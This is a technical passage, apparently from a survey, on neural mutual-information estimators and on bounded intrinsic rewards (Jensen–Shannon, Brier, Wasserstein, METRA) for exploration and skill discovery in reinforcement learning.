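The last estimator fits one probability model to X alone and another to X given Y, then subtracts the second model's entropy from the first's. It came closest in every column, although this version had the advantage of correctly assuming a Gaussian. It gives neither an upper nor a lower bound. The other estimators' values were too low here, partly because each training step used fresh samples, which left nothing to memorise. All these results are best cases, since the experimenters tuned every estimator using the true answer. The first two estimators were highly unstable when the mutual information was large, and numerical overflow often ruined their estimates.

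### Turning an estimate into a reward

*Mutual Information State Intrinsic Control*, or MUSIC (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2021), uses MINE to estimate the mutual information between the agent's own state, such as the position of a robot's gripper, and the state of its surroundings, such as the position of an object on a table. This estimate is the agent's reward. A robot that never touches the object receives little reward, because the object's position is then unrelated to the gripper's.

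They train the scoring network on whole trajectories, shuffling the gripper's states in time within each one. The reward for a single step uses only two adjacent moments. With o for the object and g for the gripper, and with the shuffle swapping the two gripper states, it is

r = ½·[T(o₁,g₁) + T(o₂,g₂)] − ln{½·[exp T(o₁,g₂) + exp T(o₂,g₁)]}.

For example, the score could be k times the product of the object's and gripper's positions, each measured in metres from where it was at the first moment. The first moment and both swapped pairs then score zero, which leaves r = ½·k·Δo·Δg, where Δo and Δg are the distances the object and gripper moved. If either stays still, the reward is zero. This fits what Zhao and colleagues saw in a recorded trajectory, where the reward peaked as the robot picked up a cube and stayed near zero when it held the cube still.

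With k = 1 and movements of 2 cm, r is 0.0002. Zhao and colleagues warn that the raw reward can be small compared with the task reward, which is the opposite of the usual worry about unbounded objectives. In the robot experiments, they multiply it by 5,000 and then clip the result between 0 and 1, so the reward reaches its maximum of 1 when the estimate is 0.0002.

The clipping keeps a runaway scoring network from producing a huge reward, since the discounted return can never exceed 1/(1 − γ), but it doesn't stop the scores from growing. If k rises from 1 to 100, a joint movement of 2 mm earns the same full reward as a movement of 2 cm did before. As the scores grow, the robot gets more reward for the same behaviour until it reaches the cap, and then it gains nothing from larger movements. A designer should therefore log how often the clipping takes effect, along with the average reward.

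In the published tests, which used five random seeds, a simulated arm trained with MUSIC learned to pick up an object without any task reward. Adding MUSIC to a task reward and a goal-reaching reward raised the success rate from 21% to 95% on a pushing task and from 4% to 49% on a pick-and-place task. A version with a different type of estimator did about equally well, so the benefit probably came from choosing the gripper and object as the two variables.

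The way the designer shuffles the data also determines what the reward measures. Empowerment compares the outcome of an action with other outcomes that were possible from the same state. Shuffling a whole batch compares it with outcomes from other states. As Belikov shows, the estimate is then the sum of two parts:

I((S,A);S′) = I(S;S′) + I(A;S′|S).

Only the second part measures control. For example, an agent with broken controls might be equally likely to be in any of 1,000 rooms and never leave the one it is in. Its current state determines its next state, so the first part is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, while the second is zero. Belikov warns that an agent trained on such a reward may settle in a few easily predictable states. He applies the same argument to TWISTER, a world model that uses InfoNCE to match predicted and actual later states, in case a designer reuses its training signal as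 a reward. The log N limit would bound that reward, but the reward would still favour the wrong behaviour.

Belghazi and colleagues used MINE to make an image generator's output more varied. They warned that the mutual-information estimate, being unbounded, could swamp the other objective, so that the generator ended up maximising mutual information regardless of image quality. To prevent this, they compared the gradients of the two objectives, which determine how training changes the generator's parameters, and shortened the mutual-information gradient whenever it was longer than the other.

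They suggest this whenever MINE is maximised, but it is poorly suited to sparse-reward exploration. Before the agent has found any task reward, the task gradient is zero or close to it, so the rule would shrink the intrinsic gradient to match when the agent most needs it to explore.

### Recent evidence on estimator stability

In *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) studied what happens when an estimator is trained repeatedly on the same data. Their test data had 500 dimensions on each side, but only ten hidden variables linked the two sides, and the true mutual information was 2.77 nats. They trained the InfoNCE and SMILE estimators on either 256 or 16,384 pairs.

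In every case, the estimate on the training data rose past the true value with no visible bend in the curve. InfoNCE eventually levelled off at its limit. On held-out data, the estimate rose for a while and then collapsed. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) also notes that such lower bounds "can grow indefinitely" as the network overfits.

Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore stop training where the held-out estimate peaks and report the training estimate at that point. They also recommend repeating the calculation on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data. If the estimate changes steadily with the amount of data, they extrapolate to an unlimited amount; otherwise, they report failure. When the true mutual information was 5.55 nats, SMILE still greatly overestimated it with large samples. Adding noise to the network's internal representations, with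 a penalty for making them too precise, corrected this.

These methods need data with a simple structure. When the same 2.77 nats were spread over 500 hidden variables, even 100,000 samples were not enough for a reliable estimate. Data from a robot arm and one object may well be simple enough, but data from a crowded video scene may not be.

The audit by Rahimimovassagh and colleagues also found a repeatability problem when estimating how much information the internal representations of protein language models carry about the combined effects of mutations. In one case, the same code, data and random seed gave −0.064 nats in one run and 0.623 in another. They could reproduce either value by switching machines, but they tested only this case and do not attribute the difference to any particular component. Changing only the shuffling method, while keeping the trained networks fixed, moved the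 average estimates by 0.30 to 0.35 nats.

Estimates that agree across seeds can still be wrong. On artificial data with 4,096 or 5,120 dimensions and about 7,400 training examples, MINE, SMILE and the version with limits on both terms all gave consistent estimates well below the true value. At the stronger of two signal levels, a network that received only the informative direction of the data recovered 93% to 99% of the information, so the information was present but the ordinary estimators underestimated it in so many dimensions. An intrinsic reward built on them might be close to zero even when an agent has real control over the environment.

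Another approach is to train the estimator in advance. *MIST* (Gritsai, Richards and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on 625,000 artificial distributions with known mutual information. The network takes a set of samples and returns an estimate with an uncertainty range, and it runs orders of magnitude faster than earlier neural estimators. If the designer freezes this network, the reward cannot rise through further training of the estimator. The agent could still seek out data for which the network overestimates mutual information, so the method would need testing as a reward before use.

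### How to detect a false rise

The most useful check on a learned estimate is to compute it on data not used in training. The designer freezes the policy, runs new episodes and applies the scoring network to them without updating it. The training and test data must come from separate episodes, because adjacent frames of one episode are nearly identical, and a network that has memorised one will score the other almost the same way.

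A network that has only memorised its training pairs scores every fresh pair 0, shuffled or not, so its held-out estimate drops to 0 however large c is. If the training estimate keeps rising while the held-out estimate falls, the designer should go back to the version of the network from around the held-out peak. As a control, the designer can also train the same network on deliberately mismatched pairs. Their true mutual information is zero, so the estimate on fresh mismatched pairs shows how large a value the method can produce from noise. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues set such a floor for each estimator, at values from about 0.008 to 0.038 nats.

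A rise on fresh data does not necessarily mean that the agent behaves differently, because the scoring network may only have become better at detecting an existing relationship. To check, the designer can save some episodes from early in training, exclude them from the network's training data, and score them again later. If the estimate has risen as much for the saved episodes as for new ones, the network has improved. If it has risen only for new episodes, the agent's behaviour has changed. Saved episodes can also be used to detect the flat reward in MIME, where the error decreases on both old and new observations.

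The held-out test can miss an overestimate when the two variables are very closely linked. Suppose y always falls within a narrow band around x, and a shuffled pair lands in that band once in a million times. The true mutual information is about ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats. A network that outputs c inside the band and 0 outside it will output c on every fresh unshuffled pair. With only 1,000 shuffled pairs, there is a 99.9% chance that none lands in the band, in which case the held-out estimate is c, for any c.

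Deterministic simulators, where an action fixes the next position exactly, easily produce such links. A held-out estimate is therefore hard to trust once it exceeds the logarithm of the number of shuffled pairs, which is 6.9 nats for 1,000 pairs. The designer can raise that threshold by using more shuffled pairs, or can average over all N² combinations and accept a limit of ln N on the estimate.

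## Replacing KL divergence with a bounded measure

Tests on fresh data reveal an inflated estimate only after training has produced it. Replacing KL divergence with a measure that has an upper limit for every pair of distributions can prevent this kind of inflation from the start. The limit caps each reward, but the agent may still get the most reward by learning less than it could.

### The Jensen–Shannon divergence

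The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares P and Q with their equal mixture, M = ½(P + Q), instead of with each other:

JS(P,Q) = ½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M).

M is an equal mixture of P and Q, so by the mixture bound, the KL divergence of each from M is at most ln 2. The average of these two divergences, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is therefore also at most ln 2. It is zero when P and Q are identical and ln 2 (about 0.693 nats, or 1 bit) when they have no outcomes in common. It stays finite even if Q gives zero probability to an outcome that is possible under P.

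For N distributions, M is the average of all N. Each distribution makes up 1/N of M, so the divergence is at most ln N. The skill-discovery objective is already a Jensen–Shannon divergence of this kind, with one distribution of states per skill.

The two bell curves one unit apart show the difference from KL divergence. There is no simple formula for the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two Gaussians with the same spread. However, *A note on the f-divergences between multivariate location-scale families* (2022) shows that it depends only on the distance between their centres, measured in units of the spread, and that it always increases with that distance. Numerical integration gives these values:

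| Standard deviation of both curves | KL divergence, nats | Jensen–Shannon divergence, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.337 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0.633 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.693 |
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.693 |

If the agent has only samples, it can estimate the divergence with a classifier. *Statistical divergences in high-dimensional hypothesis testing* (2024) trains a network to tell samples of P from samples of Q, then subtracts its average loss on fresh samples from ln 2. The estimate is zero if the network assigns equal probability to both, which gives a loss of ln 2, and rises to ln 2 if the network is perfect and has no loss. Because the loss cannot be negative, the estimate cannot exceed ln 2, even if the network has memorised its training data. MINE's estimate has no such bound. The classifier's estimate can still fall below zero if the network is confident and wrong.

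### What the limit costs

Once two distributions hardly overlap, moving them further apart barely changes the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.1, increasing the distance between their means from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.23 nats, but increasing it from 1 to 2 adds less than a millionth of a nat. Beyond about twelve standard deviations, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the value to ln 2, so the reward stops changing. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) plots this flattening alongside the Wasserstein distance, which keeps growing as the distributions separate.

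*Wasserstein GAN* (2017) gives an extreme example with two parallel line segments, each carrying a uniform distribution. Unless the segments coincide, they share no points and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is ln 2, however far apart they are. Its slope is therefore zero, which gives a learning algorithm no direction in which to move a segment. A deterministic simulator can create the same problem, since each predicted next state may be a single point.

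Whether the flattening is a fault depends on what the reward is for. Suppose an agent has two equally plausible models of its environment that predict next states many standard deviations apart. One observation will settle which model is right, so it provides 1 bit of information whether the predictions differ by one metre or ten. But if the designer wants a robot to travel further, a reward that stops changing after the first few standard deviations is of little use.

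The flattening can also be useful when mutual information would be infinite. *EMI* (2018), an exploration method that learns compact representations of states and actions, trains them with a Jensen–Shannon estimate of mutual information because that estimate is bounded. If an action exactly determines the next state and both are continuous, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their joint distribution and the product of their marginal distributions is only ln 2. Making an already precise sensor more precise adds almost nothing to this divergence.

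As with the penalty in *DyJR*, the reward for a single sample can exceed the limit on the divergence. *MaD-RL* (2026), which trains language models to match a target distribution of answers, points this out for its own Jensen–Shannon objective. Differentiating the divergence gives a reward for answer z of

½·ln[M(z)/P(z)],

where P is the model's current distribution and M is its equal mixture with the target. This can't fall below −0.35 nats, but it has no upper limit. If the target gives an answer a probability of one half and the model gives it one in a million, the reward is 6.2 nats. *MaD-RL* therefore smooths the probabilities. With a minimum of 0.001 on the model's probability, for example, no reward could exceed 3.1 nats.

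The limit also no longer applies when samples come from the wrong distribution. *DyJR* samples only from past answers that succeeded, so its average penalty is not exactly a Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the paper therefore calls the penalty a surrogate.

### Disagreement among models

Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to estimate, before an agent acts, how much it would learn from the action. Their method, MAX, starts from expected information gain, which is the entropy of the agent's overall forecast of the next state minus the average entropy of the forecasts from the individual models it considers possible. This difference equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence among those forecasts, weighted by the agent's belief in each model.

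No agent can keep track of every possible model of a complex environment. Shyam and colleagues therefore train an ensemble of N networks separately and give each a weight of 1/N:

u(s,a) = H(average forecast) − average of H(each forecast).

This is the same measure of disagreement as in Strouse and colleagues' bonus for new states, applied to forecasts instead of skill labels. The ln N limit caps the reward per step at 1.10 nats for the three networks in the paper's simplest tests and 3.47 nats for the 32 in its robot tests. The total over a run can be larger, because the networks keep training and may start to disagree about each new area the agent reaches.

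For continuous states, each network predicts a Gaussian, and the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no exact formula. Shyam and colleagues replace ordinary entropy with the quadratic Rényi entropy,

H₂(P) = −ln ∫ p(x)² dx,

which does have one. For the two bell curves one unit apart, the resulting divergence is ln 2 − ln[1 + e^(−1/(4σ²))]. That is 0.117 nats for σ = 1 and 0.693 nats for σ = 0.1 or 0.01, close to the ordinary Jensen–Shannon values.

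The upper limit is still ln N after this change. Squaring the average of N densities gives the square of each density plus products of different densities, all divided by N². The products are never negative, so the integral of the squared average is at least the sum of the integrals of the squared densities, divided by N². Taking logarithms then gives the limit of ln N.

Unlike the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence, the Rényi version can be negative. Suppose two networks predict the same mean for each of 20 coordinates, but one predicts twice the standard deviation of the other. The ordinary divergence is positive because the predictions differ, but the Rényi version is −5.5 nats. An agent rewarded with the Rényi version would avoid a place where it has something to learn.

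A further step in MAX largely removes this problem. It moves every predicted variance nine-tenths of the way towards a fixed upper bound, leaving them all within about 10% of the bound. In the 20-coordinate example, the largest difference in spread still possible would give only −0.06 nats. Shyam and colleagues introduced the step for a different reason, to stop the agent wasting effort on matching tiny variances in deterministic environments. The distance at which the reward flattens out then depends mostly on the designer's upper bound rather than on the networks' confidence.

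### What the MAX experiments show

The simplest test was a chain of 50 states in which the left and right actions were swapped in about half the states. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes. Two methods that explored without planning had tried only 40% after 60 episodes, although one of them had a perfect record of which transitions were new.

MAX explored more slowly when one state near the start moved the agent at random. Each network had trained on only a few of the random outcomes, so the networks disagreed about the probabilities, and this disagreement attracted the agent to that state. An ensemble therefore needs enough data before it can distinguish noise from a lack of data.

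In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot using MAX reached the far end within 40 episodes (12,000 steps), by which point robots that explored without planning were about halfway. Shyam and colleagues also tested a version that kept MAX's divergence but did not plan with the learned models, and another that planned but used the variance of the predictions as its reward. The full method did best, and planning with the variance beat using the divergence without planning, so planning probably contributed more than the choice of measure. No agent used an unbounded version of the same reward, so the experiments do not show whether bounding it helped.

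Limiting the reward for each step does not prevent an agent from counting the same information more than once when it plans. Shyam and colleagues report that, on the chain, their agent sometimes planned to move back and forth between two uncertain states. It counted the full reward for every visit, even though it would learn from the first visit and have less to gain from the next. If the agent can learn at most 1 bit from a transition, it should not count 10 bits for a plan that crosses it ten times.

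### A bounded reward for asking questions

KL divergence can become infinite when a program's belief gives some values zero probability. *What Does the User Want?* (Geishauser, Hu and colleagues, 2021) trains a dialogue system that helps people find a restaurant or a laptop. For each preference, such as the price range, the system keeps a probability distribution over the possible values. One policy asks questions to find out what the user wants, and another does everything else, including ending the conversation.

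The task reward is −1 per turn and 20 at the end for success. This can mislead the questioning policy, which is penalized even for good questions if the other policy says goodbye too soon. Geishauser and colleagues therefore give the questioning policy its own reward, the divergence between the distributions before and after the user's answer.

Geishauser and colleagues chose the Jensen–Shannon divergence over KL because it is bounded, symmetric and defined for every pair of distributions. In their example, the system first assigns probability 1 to the user not having named a price range. The user then asks for something cheap, and the probabilities become 0.5 for cheap, 0.3 for moderate and 0.2 for expensive. The KL divergence is infinite in both directions because each distribution gives zero probability to every outcome that is possible under the other, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence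 is 1 bit. When the user confirms, the probability of cheap rises to 0.95, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence for this second update is 0.22 bits.

The example also shows a drawback of the limit. If the system had understood the request perfectly and given "cheap" a probability of 1, the reward would still have been 1 bit. A clear answer and a vague one receive the same reward when both rule out the old belief entirely.

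Geishauser and colleagues found that a simple threshold worked better than using the divergence itself as the reward. In the final version, called FeudalGain, a question gets a reward of +1 if the divergence is at least 0.2 bits and −1 otherwise. The threshold now bounds the reward, so even an infinite KL divergence would give only +1. Switching to KL would therefore change the reward only for answers that the two measures place on different sides of the threshold.

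The tests covered 18 simulated settings, with three subject areas and varying levels of noise. FeudalGain matched or beat the previous best method in most of them, and its advantage was largest early in training. After 400 training dialogues, the average success rate for Cambridge restaurants was 92.5% with FeudalGain and 86.4% with the previous best method. After 4,000, the rates were 97.7% and 96.4%.

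In a trial with people, Geishauser and colleagues collected 400 dialogues with FeudalGain and 400 with an earlier system that lacked the intrinsic reward. Both had trained on only 200 simulated dialogues. FeudalGain's dialogues were shorter, and users rated 71% of them as successful, compared with 43% for the earlier system. The comparison supports giving the questioning policy its own immediate reward, but it doesn't show whether that reward should use Jensen–Shannon or KL divergence, because no version used KL.

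### Bounded rewards that favour learning less

Viteri and colleagues offer a stronger test of whether a limit is enough, because they calculate exactly which policies maximise bounded and unbounded rewards in the same environment. Four of their rewards measure how an observation changes the agent's belief about which world it is in, where a world is one way the environment could respond to actions. In the table, q is a world's probability before the observation, p is its probability afterwards, and each sum runs over all worlds.

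The example has sixteen equally likely worlds, one for each combination of four unknown bits. The agent's first action determines whether it learns all four bits at once or learns three, one per step, and never the fourth.

| Reward | Formula | Four bits at once | Three bits, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | Σ p·log₂(p/q) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | Σ (p − q)² | 0.94 | 0.44 |
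| Hellinger | Σ (√p − √q)² | 1.5 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | Σ \|p − q\| | 1.875 | 3 |

The Brier, Hellinger and absolute rewards cannot exceed 2 for a single observation, while information gain has no general upper bound. But an agent that maximises the Hellinger or absolute reward chooses to learn three bits when it could learn four.

When the agent learns all four bits at once, the true world's probability rises from 1/16 to 1, a change of 15/16. The other fifteen probabilities fall from 1/16 to zero, which adds another 15/16, so the absolute reward is 1.875. When the agent learns only one bit, eight worlds rise in probability from 1/16 to 1/8 and the other eight fall to zero. These sixteen changes of 1/16 give a reward of 1. Each later bit also adds a reward of 1, because it again moves half of the probability from the eliminated worlds to the remaining ones.

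Discounting reduces the return from the slower option, but Viteri and colleagues prove that the Hellinger and absolute rewards still favour three bits for every discount factor from 0.9 upwards. Solving for the crossover points gives about 0.85 for Hellinger and 0.56 for absolute.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence between successive beliefs has the same fault. Learning four bits at once gives 0.83 bits of divergence, while learning three bits one at a time gives 0.31 each, or 0.93 in total. FeudalGain's threshold of 0.2 bits would widen the gap. Each of these updates exceeds it, so learning three bits separately would earn three rewards of +1, while learning four at once would earn only one. In the dialogue system, however, another policy decides when to hand over to the questioner, and its turn penalty should discourage needless questions.

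### Payment for the result or for the path

Information gain and the Brier reward avoid this fault because their expected totals depend only on the agent's first and last beliefs. For an exact Bayesian agent, the average of the possible new probabilities of a world equals its old probability, so E[p] = q. Expanding the square gives

E[(p − q)²] = E[p²] − 2q·E[p] + q² = E[p²] − q².

When these terms are added up over several observations, everything in the middle cancels. The expected total Brier reward is therefore

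E[Σ p_last²] − Σ p_first².

The sum of squared probabilities starts at 16 × (1/16)² = 1/16. After three bits, two worlds remain with probability ½ each and the sum is ½, so the total reward is ½ − 1/16 = 7/16. After four bits, one world has probability 1 and the sum is 1, so the total reward is 1 − 1/16 = 15/16. The same argument works for information gain, with negative entropy in place of the sum of squares.

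The Hellinger and absolute rewards have no such score, so splitting the same evidence into smaller pieces increases the total reward. Learning all four bits one at a time would give 2.34 under Hellinger and 4 under absolute, while learning them at once would give 1.5 and 1.875, even though the agent would end up with the same knowledge. Under the absolute reward, learning two bits separately gives 2, which is more than any single observation could give, even one that revealed everything about the environment.

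The distinction also separates two uses of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. MAX measures the divergence among different models' forecasts. If the agent kept a fixed list of models and updated its belief in each by Bayes' rule, this divergence would be its expected information gain, and the total reward would depend only on how much it had learned about which model was right. FeudalGain measures the divergence between the belief before and after an answer, so its total reward depends on the path the belief takes.

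A designer can make the total reward depend only on the agent's initial and final beliefs by choosing a score for beliefs and rewarding the agent with the change in that score after each observation. These rewards sum to the final score minus the initial score, so a bounded score gives a bounded total. A single reward can be negative if an observation makes the agent less certain, so a network that forgets and relearns gains no net reward.

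The Brier reward has a practical drawback in large problems. Ruling out half of m equally likely worlds gives a reward of 1/m, so with about a million worlds, the reward is a millionth for the first bit and one half for the last. Information gain gives a reward of 1 bit in both cases. An agent that learns about a large environment one bit at a time would therefore receive almost no Brier reward until it had nearly finished, and a discount factor would reduce the later rewards further.

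### The alarm machine and the theorem for finitely many worlds

On the alarm machine, inspecting earns more than playing under all four belief rewards for every discount factor below 1, though the margin may be small. With information gain and γ = 0.99, inspecting earns about 1.96 bits and playing about 1.91.

Without discounting, every policy earns the same total over an endless run, which is 2 bits for the information reward and 2/3 for the Brier reward. An agent that skipped inspection but keeps listening will eventually hear any alarm that rings, and it becomes more certain that none will as the silence continues, so on average its uncertainty disappears. But at any finite time it still cannot tell a silent machine from one whose alarm is set for later. The Hellinger and absolute rewards do better here because they still select inspection. Rewarding the path that beliefs take can therefore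 help or harm, depending on the environment.

The tie arises because there are infinitely many possible alarm times. Viteri and colleagues prove that with finitely many worlds, each with a positive prior probability, the undiscounted information and Brier totals are always higher for the policy that explores better. As on the alarm machine, one policy explores better than another if its record can simulate the other's but not the reverse. If some policy's record can simulate every other policy's, the policies that maximise the total are exactly those with this property.

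The theorem covers any continuous, strictly convex score, such as the sum of squares or negative entropy. Strict convexity means that the score of the average of two different beliefs is always lower than the average of their scores. The proof requires the least likely world to have a fixed positive prior probability a. If a simulation has an average error of ε across worlds, its error in any one world is then at most ε/a. With infinitely many worlds, the probabilities have no positive minimum, so the average error can approach zero while the error in some world stays at one half. Viteri and colleagues extend the result to some infinite classes of worlds, but the extension does not cover the alarm machine.

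The theorem does not cover discounted totals. With γ = 0.99, for example, 2 bits gained after 100 steps have a present value of only 0.73 bits. An agent that had to choose would therefore take 1 bit now, even if the later 2 bits included that same bit.

### Other bounded objectives

Several objectives that do not involve beliefs are also bounded but still favour poor exploration. Viteri and colleagues give a three-state example for state-visitation entropy, which rewards an agent for spreading its visits evenly across states. The agent starts in one state and can move to either of two others, where it must stay. One action reveals an unknown bit by moving to the matching state, and the other moves to either state at random. The entropy cannot exceed ln 3, but every policy that maximises it takes the random action, because this spreads the visits more evenly across runs.

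The objective of *Diversity is All You Need* fails differently. In a five-state example with two skills, one action reads an unknown bit and two others lead to labelled states. The objective rewards distinguishable skills and reaches its maximum of ln 2 only if the two skills never visit the same state, so at most one of them can use the reading action. The agent picks each skill half the time, so it reads the bit in at most half its runs, although it could read it in every run.

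Viteri and colleagues also study compression progress, which rewards an agent for finding a shorter description of its own record. Whether the total reward is finite depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. They consider a machine with one button that reveals an unknown bit and another that gives a random bit. They show that, for any fixed language, one way of wiring the buttons makes the useless button an optimal choice. This happens whether the total reward is finite or infinite, so the lack of a limit is not the cause.

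### A score with both properties, and its limits

Viteri and colleagues construct a score that always lies between 0 and 1 and rewards every improvement in exploration, even with infinitely many possible worlds. They list experiments the agent could have performed and, for each one, measure how badly the agent's record simulates the results in the world where the simulation is worst. The score is 1 minus a weighted average of these errors.

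The score is hard to use in practice. Viteri and colleagues prove that, for some simple classes of worlds, no algorithm can calculate it to arbitrary precision for every policy. Complete exploration may also be impossible. If the agent's first action reveals one of two bits and permanently hides the other, no policy can get a perfect score, and the weights determine which policy scores best.

Simpler versions were also tested in 22 small environments with four or eight possible worlds. Each policy had three steps to gather evidence and was scored on how well its record could simulate the hardest of 32,768 possible four-step plans. In 18 environments, a policy that minimised its average error on three-step plans did better than one that maximised the Brier reward. It tied in two and did worse in two. However, an earlier test of a similar objective, which measured how accurately the evidence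 identified features of the world, found no wins, five ties and five losses against the Brier reward.

All these calculations assume the agent has an exact list of possible worlds. A neural network has no such list, so the calculations don't show how often a trained agent would choose to learn less.

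## Replacing KL divergence with a distance between states

A bounded divergence still gives an agent no reason to travel far. KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence depend only on the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome, not on how far apart the outcomes are. So an agent with fifty skills could earn almost the full 3.91 nats on a circle with a radius of less than 5 cm, and would earn hardly any more on a circle a thousand times larger.

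Ozair and colleagues attribute this to a property of KL divergence, which keeps the same value under any reversible transformation of the data. For example, stretching every final position a thousandfold leaves it unchanged. They instead propose a measure that depends on the distance between states.

### The Wasserstein distance

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare the idea to reshaping one pile of sand into another. The work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. A transport plan pairs each portion of P with a place in Q, and the Wasserstein distance is the average distance moved under the cheapest plan:

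W(P,Q) = min E[d(x,y)],

where x comes from P, y comes from Q, and d is a distance that the designer chooses.

For the two bell curves one unit apart, one plan shifts everything by one unit, so the average distance moved is 1. No plan can have a smaller average distance, because the mean has to move by one unit. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 1 for every σ.

| Gap between centres | σ | KL, nats | Jensen–Shannon, nats | Wasserstein |
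|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.111 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.693 | 10 |

A gap of 1 with σ = 0.01 and a gap of 10 with σ = 0.1 give the same KL divergence, because each gap is 100 standard deviations. The Wasserstein distance differs between the two cases.

Searching through transport plans is expensive, so many methods use an equivalent formula, the dual form:

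W(P,Q) = max {E_P[f] − E_Q[f]}.

The maximum is over all 1-Lipschitz functions f, meaning those whose values at any two points differ by at most the distance between the points. Under any transport plan, E_P[f] − E_Q[f] is the average of f(x) − f(y), which is at most the average distance moved. So E_P[f] − E_Q[f] cannot exceed the smallest average distance that any plan achieves, and by the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, its maximum over f equals that distance. For the bell curves, f(x) = x gives 1 − 0 = 1.

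A network can represent f, as in MINE, but here memorising the data cannot make the estimate grow without limit. The network's score for an observed pair can exceed its score for a shuffled pair by at most the distance between the two, so the estimate never exceeds the largest distance in the data. The estimate can still be too high. For two unrelated streams of random numbers, the true value is zero, but a finite set of observed pairs never exactly matches a set of shuffled ones, and a flexible network would fit that difference and give an estimate above zero.

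### A Wasserstein version of mutual information

Ozair and colleagues replace the KL divergence in mutual information with the Wasserstein distance and call the result the Wasserstein dependency measure:

I_W(X;Y) = W(p(x,y), p(x)p(y)).

They tested the idea on image representation learning, without an agent. In one test, each image held up to nine handwritten characters from different alphabets, and its partner held the next letter of each alphabet. The representation had to preserve the identity of every character. With 50,000 training pairs, InfoNCE did almost perfectly with one character (55 combinations) or two (2,860), but its performance dropped sharply at three, where the 137,280 combinations outnumber the training pairs. The Wasserstein version always did better and declined more gradually, though neither came close to perfect with nine characters. On photographs of faces cut in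 half, the scores were 0.87 and 0.82 with one type of network and 0.87 and 0.85 with another.

The practical method from Ozair and colleagues keeps InfoNCE's formula, including its log N limit, and adds a penalty on scoring functions that change too steeply. Its improvement over InfoNCE therefore supports limiting the slope, which stops the network from amplifying one small difference and forces it to use more of the image. The method measures distance between images pixel by pixel, which would be a poor guide to how far a robot has moved.

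### Early uses for skills

He, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained separate policies to visit states far from those the others visit. Their simplest version has two policies and a network f. In state s, the first policy receives a reward of f(s) and the second receives −f(s), which pushes the states they visit apart.

The size of that reward depends on the method used to limit the network's slope. He et al. restricted every weight to a small range, which gives the distance multiplied by an unknown constant. In their calibration test, true distances of 2 and 64 produced estimates of 0.0034 and 0.035. The estimate rose only about tenfold for a 32-fold increase in distance, so a designer could not read the estimate as a distance in metres.

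Their preferred version, which needs no network, projects the states of two policies onto random lines, sorts them along each line, and matches them in order. It then measures the distance between each matched pair in the original space. It estimated the same two calibration distances as 3.2 and 64.2 in less than a hundredth of a second. Each state in an episode receives its own share of the total distance as reward, so the agent doesn't have to wait until the end of the episode.

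With more than two policies, each policy's reward is its distance to the nearest other policy. The average distance would be a worse choice because it can favour copying an existing policy. Suppose two policies stay at 0 on a ten-metre track and a third stays at 10. A fourth policy that copies the one at 10 has an average distance of 6.7 metres from the others, while one that goes to the empty middle has an average of only 5. If the reward is the distance to the nearest policy, the copy gets 0 and the policy in the middle gets 5.

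The comparison used ten policies on simulated robots and two mutual-information methods, *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN) and DADS. DADS rewards skills that change the state predictably. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between policies.

| Robot | He and colleagues | DIAYN | DADS |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 39.2 | 13.0 | 11.8 |
| Ant | 8.6 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Humanoid | 557 | 280 | 421 |

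A classifier could identify the policy from its states at least 97.8% of the time in every case except DADS on Ant, where it managed 79%. Policies that were almost equally easy to identify could therefore be very different distances apart, as expected from the argument about KL divergence. The Wasserstein method was trained to increase these distances, so performance on later tasks is better evidence. When a controller used the policies to steer Ant through a series of goals worth 50 points each, it averaged 100 points with the Wasserstein policies, 46 with DADS and 35 with DIAYN.

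*Wasserstein Distance Maximizing Intrinsic Control* (Durugkar, Hansen et al., 2021) measures distance in time steps and rewards each skill for moving away from its starting state. Because the starting distribution is a single state, the Wasserstein distance between it and the distribution of visited states is the average distance of the visited states from the start. The reward at each step is the rise in a learned score f, minus a penalty if another skill's score also rises. The penalty keeps the skills from all going the same way.

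In a world of four connected rooms, a mutual-information agent with four skills learned to go to the four corners of its first room. The Wasserstein agent went deep into the two adjoining rooms. It also scored higher than two mutual-information methods on three of six Atari games and about the same on the other three. Durugkar and colleagues call these results preliminary.

### How METRA builds its reward

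*METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) combines a distance measured in time steps with a reward that is quick to compute. It starts from the Wasserstein dependency measure between the state and the skill label, I_W(S;Z). In the dual form of this measure, a score f(s,z) should be high for states that the skill z visits and low for states paired with random labels. The reward could be f(s,z) minus the average score of s over many random labels, but computing that average at every step is slow.

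They therefore factor the score into a vector for the state and a vector for the label:

f(s,z) = φ(s)·ψ(z).

With enough dimensions, such products can approximate any continuous score on a closed and bounded set of states and labels. The slopes of φ and ψ are limited separately, which Park and colleagues note is not equivalent to limiting the slope of f. The difference affects how the reward grows. Suppose a robot walks a metres right if its label is +1 and a metres left if it is −1. If the distance between two state–label pairs is the distance between the states plus the distance between the labels, one transport plan changes only the labels, at an average cost of 1. The dependency measure then equals a up to one metre and stays at 1 beyond that. The factored score, with φ(s) = s and ψ(z) = z, equals a at any distance.

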